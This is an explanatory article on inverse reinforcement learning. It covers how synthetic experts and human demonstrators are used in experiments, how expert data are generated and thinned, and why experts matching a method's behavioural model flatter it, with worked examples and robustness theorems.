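# Synthetic experts and human demonstrators in inverse reinforcement learning experiments

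## What an IRL experiment needs from its demonstrator

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers an agent's goals from its behavior. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes down a reward, a number for each outcome, and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of it as possible. For many tasks nobody knows how to write down that reward, but people can still demonstrate the task. In 2000, Ng and Russell formally posed the problem of inferring a reward from demonstrations. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) report that the largest published application they know of is a route-preference model for Google Maps, with 360 million parameters fitted to 110 million trips.

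The demonstrator is the person or program that produces the behaviour. In the Google Maps case, the demonstrators were travellers. Most experiments use a program, because the experimenter wrote its reward and can check whether a method found it. How far these results apply to people depends on what the methods assume about the demonstrator.

### A walk on a grid

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) uses a navigation task small enough to describe completely. The world is a 14-by-14 grid with some walls, and seven squares carry a positive or negative reward. The state is the square where the walker stands. The walker's five actions are a step in each of four directions and staying put. Steps sometimes fail and the walker slips sideways, so one action can lead to several squares. A policy is a rule that gives the probability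 of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards the walker collects over an episode. Theoretical work usually multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. Q(s,a) is the return a walker can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on.

The IRL problem on this grid is to infer the seven rewards. The observer knows the layout and how often steps fail, and sees the walker's policy or, in practice, a sample of its walks.

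Even an unlimited number of walks would not determine the rewards. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists the simplest reasons. If every square carries the same reward, every walk is optimal, so a constant reward fits any behaviour. Multiplying all the rewards by ten does not change which walk is best. The demonstrated behaviour may also be too narrow. A walker that heads straight for the best square and stays there gives little evidence of how it ranks the other six.

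A less obvious case is potential shaping. Give each square s an arbitrary number Φ(s), and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′. Over an endless walk, the added terms cancel in pairs, leaving only −Φ(start). All walks from the same square therefore gain or lose the same amount, and their ranking does not change. With a suitable Φ, a walker rewarded only for arriving behaves exactly like one rewarded for each step towards the goal.

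Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, added a further case for worlds where moves can slip. If the reward may depend on where the walker lands, an observer can infer only the average reward over the possible landing squares, and can raise the reward for one square and lower it for another without contradicting the data. This is harmless while the learned reward is used in the world where it was learned, but the split between squares matters if the chance of slipping changes. Skalse and colleagues proved that the learned reward can then be practically anything in the states where the new world behaves differently.

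### Optimal and Boltzmann-rational demonstrators

To get from behaviour to reward at all, a method needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how the demonstrator turns rewards into actions. The oldest one is optimality: in every state the demonstrator takes an action with the highest Q. A single blunder contradicts it. Many methods therefore assume a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, which chooses actions with probability

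π(a|s) ∝ exp(βQ(s,a)),

where the probabilities in each state add up to 1. The number β sets how closely the demonstrator follows its own values. At β = 0 the values drop out and all the actions are equally likely. As β → ∞ the probability of anything but the best action goes to zero, and the model turns into optimality. In between, expensive mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. Suppose two actions have Q-values of 10 and 9. With β = 1 the demonstrator picks the better one 73% of the time when choosing between them, and with β = 5 over 99% of the time. (Notation varies. Some authors call β the temperature and others the inverse temperature, and economists write the same formula with σ = 1/β.)

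Noise in the demonstrator's choices helps an observer infer the reward. An optimal walker shows which action is best in a state, but not by how much. For a Boltzmann-rational walker, the logarithm of the ratio between two action probabilities equals β times the difference between the actions' Q-values, so an observer who knows β can calculate that difference from how often the walker takes each action. Skalse and colleagues show that a Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and changes that preserve the average reward over landing squares, whereas an optimal policy leaves open every change that keeps the same actions best.

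The observer must know β because doubling every reward and halving β produces identical behaviour. An experimenter who programs the demonstrator sets β and so knows it, but can't do this with a person. People also fit the formula only loosely. Skalse and colleagues remark that human demonstrations are rarely perfectly optimal or perfectly Boltzmann-rational.

### What three families of methods do with demonstrations

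Maximum-entropy IRL starts from features, which are measurable properties of states and actions such as "on a red square", and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them. It adds up the features along the demonstrated walks and looks for a policy with the same expected totals. Many policies qualify, and the method chooses the most random one to avoid reading more structure into the data than they contain. In the usual algorithm, which Rawat and Rust set out, each round computes the noisy policy implied by the current weights, then shifts the weights in proportion to the gap between that policy's expected feature totals and the demonstrator's. The resulting policy has the Boltzmann form, except that its Q-values allow for the walker's own future randomness. Where moves can slip, *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recommends causal entropy, which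 counts only the randomness of the walker's action choices and not that of the world. The older version counts the randomness of whole walks, which biases the result towards risk-taking. This family of methods outputs the final weights, so it does yield a reward.

Adversarial imitation learning drops the features and trains two networks against each other. The best-known version is GAIL, which Ho and Ermon introduced in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016). One network, the discriminator, learns to tell the demonstrator's state-action pairs from the learner's. The other is the learner's policy, which earns reward for fooling the discriminator and improves by reinforcement learning. Training brings the learner to visit the same states and take the same actions about as often as the demonstrator. The reward is a training signal, and according to *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018),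 a later paper on the same family, it might not correspond to a true reward. The ideal discriminator outputs the demonstrator's share of the visits to each pair. When imitation succeeds, that share is one half everywhere, so every pair earns the same reward. A variant called AIRL, by Fu and colleagues, builds potential shaping into the discriminator as a separate term, so that what remains can serve as a reward in other settings. This is guaranteed only where an action taken in a given state always leads to the same next state and the true reward depends on the state alone. In a test that Rawat and Rust describe, a simulated four-legged robot lost the use of two legs. The GAIL policy failed completely, while a robot that relearned from AIRL's reward found a new way to crawl.

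Behavioural cloning (BC) is the simplest of the three. It trains a network to predict the demonstrator's action from the state, as an image classifier is trained to predict labels from pictures. It does not assume that the actions were good. It also infers no reward, so a BC result by itself is evidence about how well the network copies the demonstrator.

### Return and reward are different outcomes

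Two of these families do not aim at a reward that can stand alone, so many experiments instead measure the return of the learned policy. They run the policy and add up the ground-truth reward, which the experimenter knows but the method is not given. This measure applies to every method and allows direct comparison between them. Experiments can also measure how close the inferred reward comes to the ground-truth reward. Which measure matters depends on the purpose. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), wrong inferred preferences are acceptable for imitation as long as they help, but not for understanding the demonstrator's motives.

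A high return does not imply a correct reward, as a construction by Rawat and Rust shows. They set the reward for action a in state s to log π(a|s), where π is the demonstrator's policy. A maximum-entropy agent with this reward (and β = 1) reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour perfectly, and so earns the same return. But under this reward the value of every square is zero on any layout, so the agent has nothing to plan for and is in effect doing behavioural cloning. If a wall is moved, an agent with the true reward would walk round it, but this agent goes on making the old moves with the old frequencies, even when they lead into the wall.

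Euclidean distance is a poor measure of how close two rewards are, as Skalse and Abate point out. It places a reward far from its tenfold multiple, although both lead to the same behaviour, and it places two tiny rewards close together even if they have opposite signs and lead to opposite behaviour. Better distances exist, and Skalse and Abate use a family of them called STARC, designed so that the distance between two rewards gives upper and lower bounds on how much return one could lose in the worst case by optimising the wrong one.

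Shah and colleagues chose an intermediate measure. They planned an optimal walk on the inferred reward, scored it by the ground-truth reward, and reported the result as a percentage of the maximum. This tests the inferred reward, but mainly at its peak. They suggest that a method can score close to the maximum on these grids just by locating the best square, in which case a high score is compatible with mistaken values for the other six.

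Their appendix also reports how accurately each method predicted the demonstrator's actions after the walls had moved, and the two measures give very different results. For an optimal demonstrator, inference through a fixed, nearly exact planner earned 98.1% of the maximum reward but predicted only 25.7% of the actions. A method that learned the reward and the demonstrator's way of planning together, from scratch, predicted 72.4% of the actions, the best figure for that demonstrator, but its inferred reward was worth only 2.6% of the maximum. High accuracy is hard for any method to reach, because several actions are often equally good in a square. The best predictor still learned almost nothing about what the demonstrator wanted, since its flexible model of planning could compensate for a wrong reward.

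### Four kinds of demonstrator

An exact planner is a program that computes Q from the rewards and the transition probabilities and then acts on it, optimally or with Boltzmann noise. It satisfies the method's assumption by construction, but it is practical only when there are few enough states. One sweep of the standard calculation takes a number of operations proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. For the grid above, that is under 200,000 operations, a trivial amount. A robot described by ten continuous measurements, each cut into ten steps, has ten billion states, which is too many for this calculation.

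For problems of that size, experimenters use an RL-trained expert, a policy trained by reinforcement learning on a known reward. Its reward is as certain as the exact planner's, but its decision rule depends on the training and may be near-optimal without being exactly optimal or exactly Boltzmann-rational. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots, warns that reinforcement learning may find strategies a person would not demonstrate, and that planners move more smoothly and directly than a human operator would.

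A simulated biased agent is a planner with a deliberate fault. For example, Shah and colleagues shortened one agent's planning horizon so that it went to a nearby reward instead of a larger one beyond that horizon. The experimenter still knows the reward, as well as the fault.

The fourth kind of demonstrator is a person, who may steer a simulated robot, drive a taxi or play a game. Some datasets combine human and synthetic demonstrations. MimicGen, which *Physical AI* describes, produced more than 50,000 demonstrations by adapting about 200 human ones to new scenes, objects and robot arms. Such datasets are mostly synthetic but retain the habits of the few people who gave the original demonstrations.

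The experimenter can read the reward in the program for the first three kinds of demonstrator, but not for a person, and this is the central difficulty. Shah and colleagues said they stayed in simulation because they needed a ground truth to score against and 8,000 demonstrations per experiment, which would have been hard to collect from people. Even a very large human dataset can't make up for the missing reward. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any reward fits any behaviour if the observer is free to choose the planning procedure, since the observer can pick one that ignores the reward and always outputs the observed policy. A less artificial example is that a perfect maximiser of some reward behaves exactly like a perfect minimiser of its negative. A method must therefore assume something about how people plan, and where that assumption is wrong, the error can end up in the inferred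 reward.

Researchers who work with people have found partial substitutes for a known reward. One is to pick a setting where the reward seems beyond dispute. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players that gives the server a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. But that study took the reward as given and inferred what the players believed about their own serves, which is a different problem from IRL. Another substitute is to test whether the method predicts behaviour it has not seen. Ziebart and colleagues fitted an early maximum-entropy model to the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, and it correctly predicted nearly 80% of the paths they had held back. That is good evidence about where the drivers would go, but nobody had a list of the drivers' true preferences to compare with the inferred ones.

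## How a synthetic expert is made

The synthetic expert for a simulated robot is often a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The experimenter records some of its episodes and gives the learner part of the recording. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues followed a procedure from earlier papers. They trained a policy on the simulator's own reward, recorded 11 episodes and kept every 20th state-action pair.

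The experimenter fixes a reward, obtains a policy that does well on it, chooses a checkpoint, records episodes, filters them, subsamples the data and hides the reward from the learner. These choices affect how hard the learner's task is and which method performs best.

### From a reward to a policy

On a small grid the experimenter can choose any reward, but robot tasks usually come with one. OpenAI Gym, a public collection of reinforcement learning tasks, supplies a reward with each task. The reward for Hopper, a one-legged robot that has to hop forwards, includes a bonus for every step the robot stays up.

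Whether a method succeeds can depend on the form of the reward. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested AIRL on random worlds with 16 states and 4 actions, where acting in one state earned 1 and everything else earned 0. This reward depends on the state alone, which is one of the conditions for AIRL's guarantee. AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant when they restricted the learned reward in the same way, but returned a shaped version when they let it depend on the action as well. A policy optimised for the shaped version did little better than chance once the transitions changed.

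In a world this small, value iteration computes the expert's policy to any precision. It starts with V(s) = 0 for every state and repeats two updates:

Q(s,a) ← r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

V(s) ← max Q(s,a) over the actions a

Here P(s′|s,a) is the probability of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. Each round multiplies the largest possible error by γ, so with γ = 0.95 that bound falls a thousandfold in about 135 rounds. Fu and colleagues used a soft version, which replaces the maximum with log Σ exp Q(s,a), so that the expert acts exactly as maximum-entropy IRL assumes. Adding Boltzmann noise to ordinary Q-values produces a similar-looking expert that fits the assumption only approximately.

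Robots with continuous joint positions need deep reinforcement learning. Ho and Ermon, in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, and Fu and colleagues used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO). TRPO runs the current policy, makes the more successful actions more likely and limits how far the policy can move in one update. Orsini and colleagues used soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains a second network to estimate Q and moves the policy towards actions with a high Q, with a bonus for randomness. Wu and Choudhury (2024) point out in *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* that the policy that maximises SAC's objective has the Boltzmann form. Training may not reach that policy.

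### Choosing a checkpoint, or several

During training, the experimenter saves copies of the network, called checkpoints. The experimenter can then use the last or best checkpoint as the strongest demonstrator and an earlier one as a weaker demonstrator on the same task.

The choice also sets the scale for the results, because many papers report scores on which a random policy gets 0 and the expert gets 1. On a simulated humanoid, Ho and Ermon's expert had an average return of 9,575. The expert in *IQ-Learn* (2021), a method that learns a Q-function from demonstrations and calculates the reward from it, had 5,313. A learner that matched its expert would score 1 in both papers. (Different versions of the task may account for part of the gap.)

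An experimenter can also pool episodes from several checkpoints or several policies. If the policies act differently in the same state, the pooled data are multimodal. They are also non-Markovian, since earlier actions in an episode can reveal which policy is acting.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, show that pooling demonstrators can work badly. They used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that move the walker elsewhere. Each of 20 programmed demonstrators knew how to use one portal and otherwise took the best route that ignored portals. They scored each inferred reward by how far the truly optimal behaviour fell short of the maximum under that reward, so 0 is ideal. Maximum-entropy IRL scored 0.564 with one demonstrator and 0.550 with all twenty. Only one demonstrator in twenty knew how to use any given portal, so the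 pooled data mostly showed walkers passing it by. Their own method looks for a reward under which no demonstrator falls short of optimal by more than a stated amount, rather than averaging the demonstrators. Its score improved from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with all twenty.

### Recording, filtering and thinning

A TRPO or SAC policy outputs a probability distribution over actions. The experimenter can sample from it or always take its central value. Taking the central value usually gets more reward, as Orsini and colleagues saw when they evaluated their learners. But in a simulator without randomness, the policy then follows the same path every time from the same start, so the data cover fewer situations and contain no recoveries from random slips.

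Wu and Choudhury illustrated the consequences with a small example. The expert descended a tree-shaped world by always taking the leftmost branch. The learner had to do the same with "shaky hands", meaning that 20% of the time a random action replaced the one it chose. One action at each node led back up, so recovery was possible. Behavioural cloning had no examples of what to do off the leftmost path and couldn't recover, but Wu and Choudhury's version of maximum-entropy IRL, which trained by acting in the world itself, was able to.

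The number of trajectories matters at least as much. On Hopper with 4 trajectories, Ho and Ermon's BC policy closed 1% of the gap between random and expert return, while GAIL closed all of it. With 25 trajectories, BC closed 95%. A paper that tested only one dataset size could therefore report a large advantage for GAIL or almost none, depending on the size it chose.

The experimenter may then filter the episodes, discarding failures or keeping only those above some return. Even a single policy produces good and bad episodes. For example, the returns of Ho and Ermon's expert for Walker, a two-legged robot, averaged 6,717 with a standard deviation of 846. Filtering raises the average quality but can distort the inferred reward when outcomes depend partly on luck. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1 chooses between a certain reward of 6 and a gamble that gives 10 or nothing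 with equal probability. The Q-values are 6 and 5, so the demonstrator takes the certain reward in 73% of episodes. If the experimenter discards the episodes that earned nothing, that share rises to 84% of those left. An observer who applies the Boltzmann formula to the remaining episodes infers a gap of 1.7 between the Q-values, when the true gap is 1.

Thinning is the step that most needs explaining. Consecutive states of a moving robot are nearly alike, so a recipe may keep one pair in 20, starting from a random point near the beginning of each episode. A full episode in the standard robot tasks lasts 1,000 steps and leaves 50 pairs. The 11 trajectories of Orsini and colleagues therefore leave

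11 × 1,000 / 20 = 550 pairs,

out of 11,000 recorded. The same arithmetic turns 4 trajectories into the 200 pairs that Kostrikov and colleagues, in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, give as enough for GAIL on most of these tasks. The budget covers only the demonstrator's data. GAIL's learner also took 25 million steps of its own on Hopper, or 125,000 for each demonstrated pair.

Orsini and colleagues say they thin the data to make the tasks harder. Kostrikov and colleagues say that BC is competitive with GAIL when given full trajectories, so some of GAIL's lead on thinned data comes from the thinning. Outside a benchmark, someone who had paid people for demonstrations would have no reason to discard 95% of the data.

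### Hiding the reward

The learner receives the remaining pairs and, for most methods, access to the simulator with the reward removed. Fu and colleagues say this simulates a case where someone wants to use reinforcement learning without writing a reward by hand.

The way episodes end can still reveal some information about the reward. A Hopper episode stops when the robot falls. GAIL commonly rewards its learner with −log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a pair came from the demonstrator. This reward is always positive, so a learner that stays up longer collects more of it. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed D at 0.5 for every pair, which gives a constant reward of about 0.69 per step and uses no demonstrations. The learner still reached a return of around 1,000, which was a third of the expert's and more than BC's. They fix this by treating the end of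 an episode as a state with a learned reward. Orsini and colleagues found that −log(1 − D) did much better than other reward formulas on tasks where episodes vary in length, but that this advantage disappeared when they applied the fix.

### Demonstrators in six papers

| Paper | Demonstrator | Demonstrations | What the paper measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) | Policies trained with TRPO on the Gym rewards | 1 to 25 trajectories, 80 to 240 for the humanoid, about 50 pairs each | Return |
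| Fu and colleagues (2017) | Policies trained with TRPO; soft value iteration in the 16-state worlds | 50 on the benchmark tasks | Return; inferred reward; return after a change in the world |
| *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) | Expert data following GAIL's set-up; people with a virtual-reality controller on two robot-arm tasks | 4 thinned trajectories; 600 full human ones | Return; task success on the arm |
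| *IQ-Learn* (2021) | Expert trajectories in simulated tasks | 1 on robot tasks, 20 on Atari games, 30 on a grid | Return; correlation of inferred and true reward |
| Wu and Choudhury (2024) | A noise-free expert on robot tasks; a fixed path in the tree | The leftmost path, in the tree | Time to reach 70% of the expert's return; return in the tree |
| Kim and colleagues (2026) | Programs with deliberately partial knowledge | 100 walks of 40 steps per demonstrator on the grid | Quality of the inferred reward |

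Only *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* in the table reports human demonstrators, which it used for two tasks of its own, reaching for a block and pushing one block next to another. Six papers are too few to show how common synthetic demonstrators are across the literature, but Orsini and colleagues call it a "very common practice" to evaluate imitation methods on synthetic demonstrations alone. They warn that this may favour methods that perform poorly on human demonstrations. The field used human demonstrations early on, when Ziebart and colleagues tested maximum-entropy IRL on the taxi drivers' routes in 2008.

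### The case for synthetic experts

The main advantage of a synthetic expert is that researchers know its true reward. In *IQ-Learn*, the inferred reward on Hopper had a correlation of 0.99 with the true one, which nobody could calculate for a human demonstrator. According to the paper, though, its rewards depend on how the simulated world behaves, so they don't carry over easily to a changed one. Knowing the true reward also lets researchers measure how much room for improvement remains. In Fu and colleagues' test on the four-legged robot with two disabled legs, the policy trained on AIRL's reward earned 130 and the GAIL policy earned −59. A policy trained on the true reward earned 316, so the new crawl learned from AIRL's reward was only a partial success.

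Once a synthetic expert has been trained, each further demonstration also takes only a little computing time. Kim and colleagues' largest grid datasets held 2,000 walks on each of 20 random maps, or 40,000 in all. Ho and Ermon report that training the expert with TRPO took about as much practice in the simulator as GAIL's learner needed to imitate it.

With that much data, an experimenter can tell whether a method is failing because it has too few demonstrations or because the method itself is flawed, which a researcher with 50 human demonstrations often can't. If a method keeps failing as the dataset grows, as maximum-entropy IRL did with the portal demonstrators, more data of the same kind won't fix it.

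Repeatable demonstrations help researchers compare methods. A saved policy stays the same, while people tire, improve with practice and change their minds about how to do a task. With the same random seed, the policy will normally reproduce the same episodes. Other laboratories benefit only if they get the policy or the recordings, since retraining can produce a better or worse expert.

Finally, an experimenter can change one thing about the demonstrator and hold the rest fixed. Kim and colleagues ran a second series on their grid in which the first demonstrator knew one portal, the second knew two, and so on up to an expert who knew all twenty. Both skill and portal coverage increased in this series, and maximum-entropy IRL improved from 0.594 to 0.330. In the series where each demonstrator knew a single portal, only coverage increased, and the method's results barely changed. These results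 suggest that the method needed better demonstrators and gained little from more varied ones. Running the same test with people would require twenty equally skilled demonstrators who each knew a different shortcut.

Kim and colleagues used the same design for a language model learning to call five arithmetic tools. Each of their five scripted demonstrators used one tool correctly and made dummy calls to the other four. They checked how often the inferred preferences ranked a correct answer above an answer with at most one wrong call. Their method did so 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with five. Maximum-entropy IRL averaged 32%, worse than the 50% that a constant reward would get.

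Making a synthetic expert requires a program that can do the task. A planner or a script is enough in a small environment, but an expert can be trained with reinforcement learning only on tasks that reinforcement learning can solve. This excludes some robot manipulation tasks that people can demonstrate.

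## Why an expert that fits the assumptions flatters the method

An IRL method can infer a wrong reward because it has too few demonstrations, because its optimiser stops short of the reward that fits best, or because the demonstrator does not act as the method assumes. Building a synthetic expert that acts as the method assumes removes the third cause. The experiment then tests the optimiser and the amount of data, and its result would be the same whether or not people act as the method assumes.

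In theory, a method should succeed when tested on a demonstrator that fits its assumptions. Skalse and Abate proved that a method which assumes a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, given unlimited data from one, converges to a reward that, in the same environment, ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. The same holds for maximum-entropy IRL with the kind of demonstrator it assumes. A good score on matched data is therefore a check that the implementation works. Skalse and Abate call a perfect match between model and data unrealistic.

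### A near reward and a far one

A single choice is enough to illustrate what happens when the match fails. A demonstrator can take a near reward of 1, which arrives after 1 step, or a far reward θ, which arrives after 5 steps. Either one ends the episode. The true θ is 2. The learner knows the size of the near reward and has to infer θ, and it assumes a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with a discount rate of 0.95 and β = 5. For a demonstrator who fits this description,

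Q(near) = 0.95 × 1 = 0.95

Q(far) = 0.95⁵ × 2 = 1.55.

With two options, the Boltzmann formula becomes

P(far) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[Q(far) − Q(near)])),

which gives 95.2%. The learner runs the calculation backwards. It takes the logarithm of the odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), divides by 5 to get the difference between the Q-values, adds 0.95 to get the discounted value of the far reward, and divides by 0.95⁵ to undo the discounting. As the observed choices accumulate, the estimate converges to 2. The table adds two demonstrators who want the same things but choose differently.

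| Demonstrator | Discount rate | β | Picks the far reward | Estimate of θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 0.95 | 5 | 95.2% | 2.00 |
| Noisier | 0.95 | 1 | 64.5% | 1.38 |
| Short-sighted | 0.7 | 5 | 14.0% | 0.76 |

The learner treats the noisier demonstrator's slips as evidence of near-indifference between the two options, so its estimate of θ, 1.38, is too low. It still ranks the options correctly, because under its discount rate the far reward is the better choice whenever θ is above 1.23. But the error could change the choice if the far reward were moved to 8 steps away. Its true value would then be 1.33, still more than the near reward, but a planner using the estimate would value it at 0.92 and take the near one.

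The short-sighted demonstrator values the far reward at 2 × 0.7⁵ = 0.34, against 0.7 for the near one, and usually takes the near one. The learner cannot represent short-sightedness, so it estimates that the far reward is smaller than the near one. A planner that used this estimate would take the near reward every time and collect a discounted value of 0.95 when 1.55 was available. More data would not correct the error. The estimate is 0.76 after both 100 and 10,000 choices, while its standard error falls from about 0.07 to 0.007.

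Neither the learner's predictions nor the return of its imitation would reveal this mistake. A matched demonstrator with θ = 0.76 would pick the far reward 14.0% of the time, the same as the short-sighted one.

Testing with a matched expert can also rank two methods in the wrong order. Suppose a rival method differs from the original only in assuming a discount rate of 0.7. From the matched expert's choices, the rival estimates θ at 7.72, and the original method looks far better. From the short-sighted demonstrator's choices, the rival estimates θ at exactly 2 and the original estimates it at 0.76. Someone who tested the methods only on matched experts would therefore choose the wrong one for short-sighted people.

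Shah and colleagues give an example of a bias that noise can't explain. A graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. People tend to underestimate how long a task will take, so the sensible conclusion is that the student wanted to finish earlier. A noisily rational model provides no basis for preferring that conclusion to the opposite one, that the student overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later.

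### The policy that soft actor-critic aims for

Nobody has to set out to build a matched expert, because soft actor-critic (SAC) aims for one by design. It looks for the policy that maximises

E[Σ γᵗ (r(s,a) + α H(π(·|s)))],

where the sum runs over the steps of an episode. H is the entropy of the policy in the current state, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is zero when the policy always takes the same action and largest when all actions are equally likely. The weight α sets how much reward the policy will give up for randomness. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the demonstrator that maximum causal entropy IRL assumes by the same objective, return plus weighted entropy.

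The Boltzmann form that Wu and Choudhury noted follows from a short calculation. Take one state and treat the values Q(a) of its actions as fixed. The policy has to maximise

Σ π(a)Q(a) − α Σ π(a) log π(a)

with probabilities that add up to 1. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another gains nothing, so the derivative Q(a) − α log π(a) − α must be the same for every action. Solving for π gives

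π(a) ∝ exp(Q(a)/α),

which is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1/α. Over many steps the form stays the same, except that Q now includes the value of future randomness. If SAC reached its optimum and the experimenter sampled the expert's actions, the expert would be exactly the demonstrator that maximum-entropy IRL assumes. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, rely on this connection when they use a SAC policy with α = 1 as the learner's model of a near-optimal player in a lunar-landing game.

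An entropy-maximising expert fits the assumptions of maximum-entropy IRL more closely than those of a method that applies Boltzmann noise to ordinary Q-values. Suppose one door leads to a room with a single action worth 1, and another leads to a room with five actions worth 0.9 each. The ordinary Q-values are 1 and 0.9, and a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1 picks the first door 52% of the time. An entropy-maximising demonstrator with α = 1 adds log 5, or 1.61, for the choice among five actions, so it values the second door at 2.51 and picks it 82% of the time. A learner that assumed ordinary Boltzmann choice would infer from the second demonstrator's behaviour that the second room contained the larger reward.

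SAC also approximates its target imperfectly. The network in Hong and colleagues' game outputs a squashed Gaussian, a bell curve bent to fit between the lowest and highest possible actions. In general, that shape can't reproduce an exponential policy with several separate peaks.

The mismatch is larger when the experimenter records the expert without noise, so that it always takes the central action. In the near-and-far example, the matched demonstrator would then pick the far reward every time. The likelihood of that record keeps rising as θ rises, so no finite estimate fits best, and the result depends on whatever limit or penalty the method places on large rewards. The method correctly identifies the far reward as the better choice at 5 steps. At 20 steps the far reward is worth only 0.72 and the near one is better, but a planner with a huge estimate of θ would still walk to the far one.

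Skalse and Abate expect that most sensible algorithms would assign a low but positive probability to actions they never observe. Even without its noise, a well-trained expert still plans with the discount rate it was trained on and has learned from the simulator's actual transitions, whereas a person may not plan with that rate or have learned from those transitions.

### What each behavioural model tolerates

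Skalse and Abate worked out exactly which departures from its assumptions each standard model is robust to. They assume unlimited data, a demonstrator who follows a different model from the learner's, and a learner that finds a reward fitting the observed policy perfectly under its own model. The learner's model counts as robust if the inferred reward is guaranteed to have the same optimal policies as the true one or, under a stricter criterion, to rank all policies in the same order.

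| Model the learner assumes | Departures that preserve the optimal policies | Departures that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None; the ranking is not determined even on matched data |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any demonstrator who takes every action sometimes and the optimal ones most often, in every state | A wrong β only |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong α only |

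The results for the Boltzmann model explain what happened to the two mismatched demonstrators. The model works with a demonstrator who is erratic, and who makes some mistakes more often than others, as long as the right action is the most frequent one in every state. The noisier demonstrator took the better option most often, so the method still identified the preferred option. The short-sighted one took the worse option most often, which violates this condition. A systematic bias causes errors in the states where it changes the most frequent action.

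A wrong β doesn't change the ranking because it multiplies the whole inferred reward by a positive number. In the near-and-far example it did more than that, because the learner treated the near reward as known and could not rescale it. A learner that inferred both rewards from choices at several distances would get 0.2 and 0.4 from the noisier demonstrator, and would still choose correctly when the far reward moved to 8 steps. An experimenter who uses SAC likewise doesn't need to give a maximum-entropy learner the value of α, because an error in α is the only kind that leaves the ranking intact under this model.

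All these results require the learner to have the right discount rate and transition probabilities. In 2022, Skalse and Abate supposed that values close to the true ones would give a similar ranking, but left the question open. In their longer treatment from 2024, they keep the conclusions in the table and add that the learned reward carries no guarantee if someone later uses it with a different discount rate, even when the demonstrations matched the model exactly.

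### How large an error can a small mismatch cause?

No model of a person will match exactly, so the size of the resulting error matters more than whether there is one. Hong and colleagues proved one discouraging theorem and one encouraging theorem about this. They describe the reward by a list of parameters θ and measure the reward error as the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters. For the error in the model they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which in each state is the average of

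log[π*(a|s) / π̃(a|s)]

over the demonstrator's actions. Here π* is the demonstrator's real policy and π̃ is the policy the learner assumes. The divergence is zero when the two agree.

The discouraging theorem concerns worlds with continuous actions. Take any assumed model, any set of demonstrations and any ε > 0, however small. There is then a demonstrator whose policy stays within a KL divergence of ε from the assumed one in every state and for every reward, and for whom every recorded action is the most likely one, but whose true parameters are far from the inferred ones. Hong and colleagues state that the squared error exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two candidate parameters. (The fraction should be a quarter. If the candidates run from 0 to 1 and the estimate is 0.5, no true value can give a squared error above 0.25. The rest of the argument stands.)

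To prove it, they draw a tiny interval around each recorded action. The demonstrator behaves as the learner assumes, except that when the true parameters equal one value θ*, the actions inside the intervals get extra probability. The learner's model leaves out this exception, so the learner infers the same reward as before, and they can choose a θ* far from that reward. Narrowing the intervals makes the KL divergence as small as desired.

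In the example, actions range from 0 to 1. High actions get more reward when θ is close to 1, and low actions get more reward when θ is close to 0. The learner observes a single action at 1 and infers that θ is about 1. θ is actually close to 0, but this demonstrator gives a very narrow range of actions around 1 a billion times their normal weight.

Hong and colleagues consider this construction contrived, and a calculation supports them. If the KL divergence stays at 0.01, only about one action in 2,000 can fall in the sliver. A dataset made up of such actions would therefore be very unusual, even though the recorded action has the highest probability density. The theorem rules out a guarantee for every possible dataset, but it does not imply that typical datasets mislead.

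The encouraging theorem averages over datasets and adds a condition. Suppose that log π(a|s;θ), as a function of θ, curves downwards at a rate of at least c > 0 for every state and action, under both the true and the assumed policy. This condition is called strong log-concavity. Then

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[KL(π* ‖ π̃)],

where θ̃ is the inferred parameter vector and θ* the true one. The average on the left is over random datasets. The average on the right is over states, weighted by how often the demonstrator visits them, and uses only the true reward. The curvature matters because it makes a wrong θ fit the data clearly worse. If the likelihood has a sharp peak, a slightly wrong model can't move the peak far. If it is nearly flat, a small push can move it a long way.

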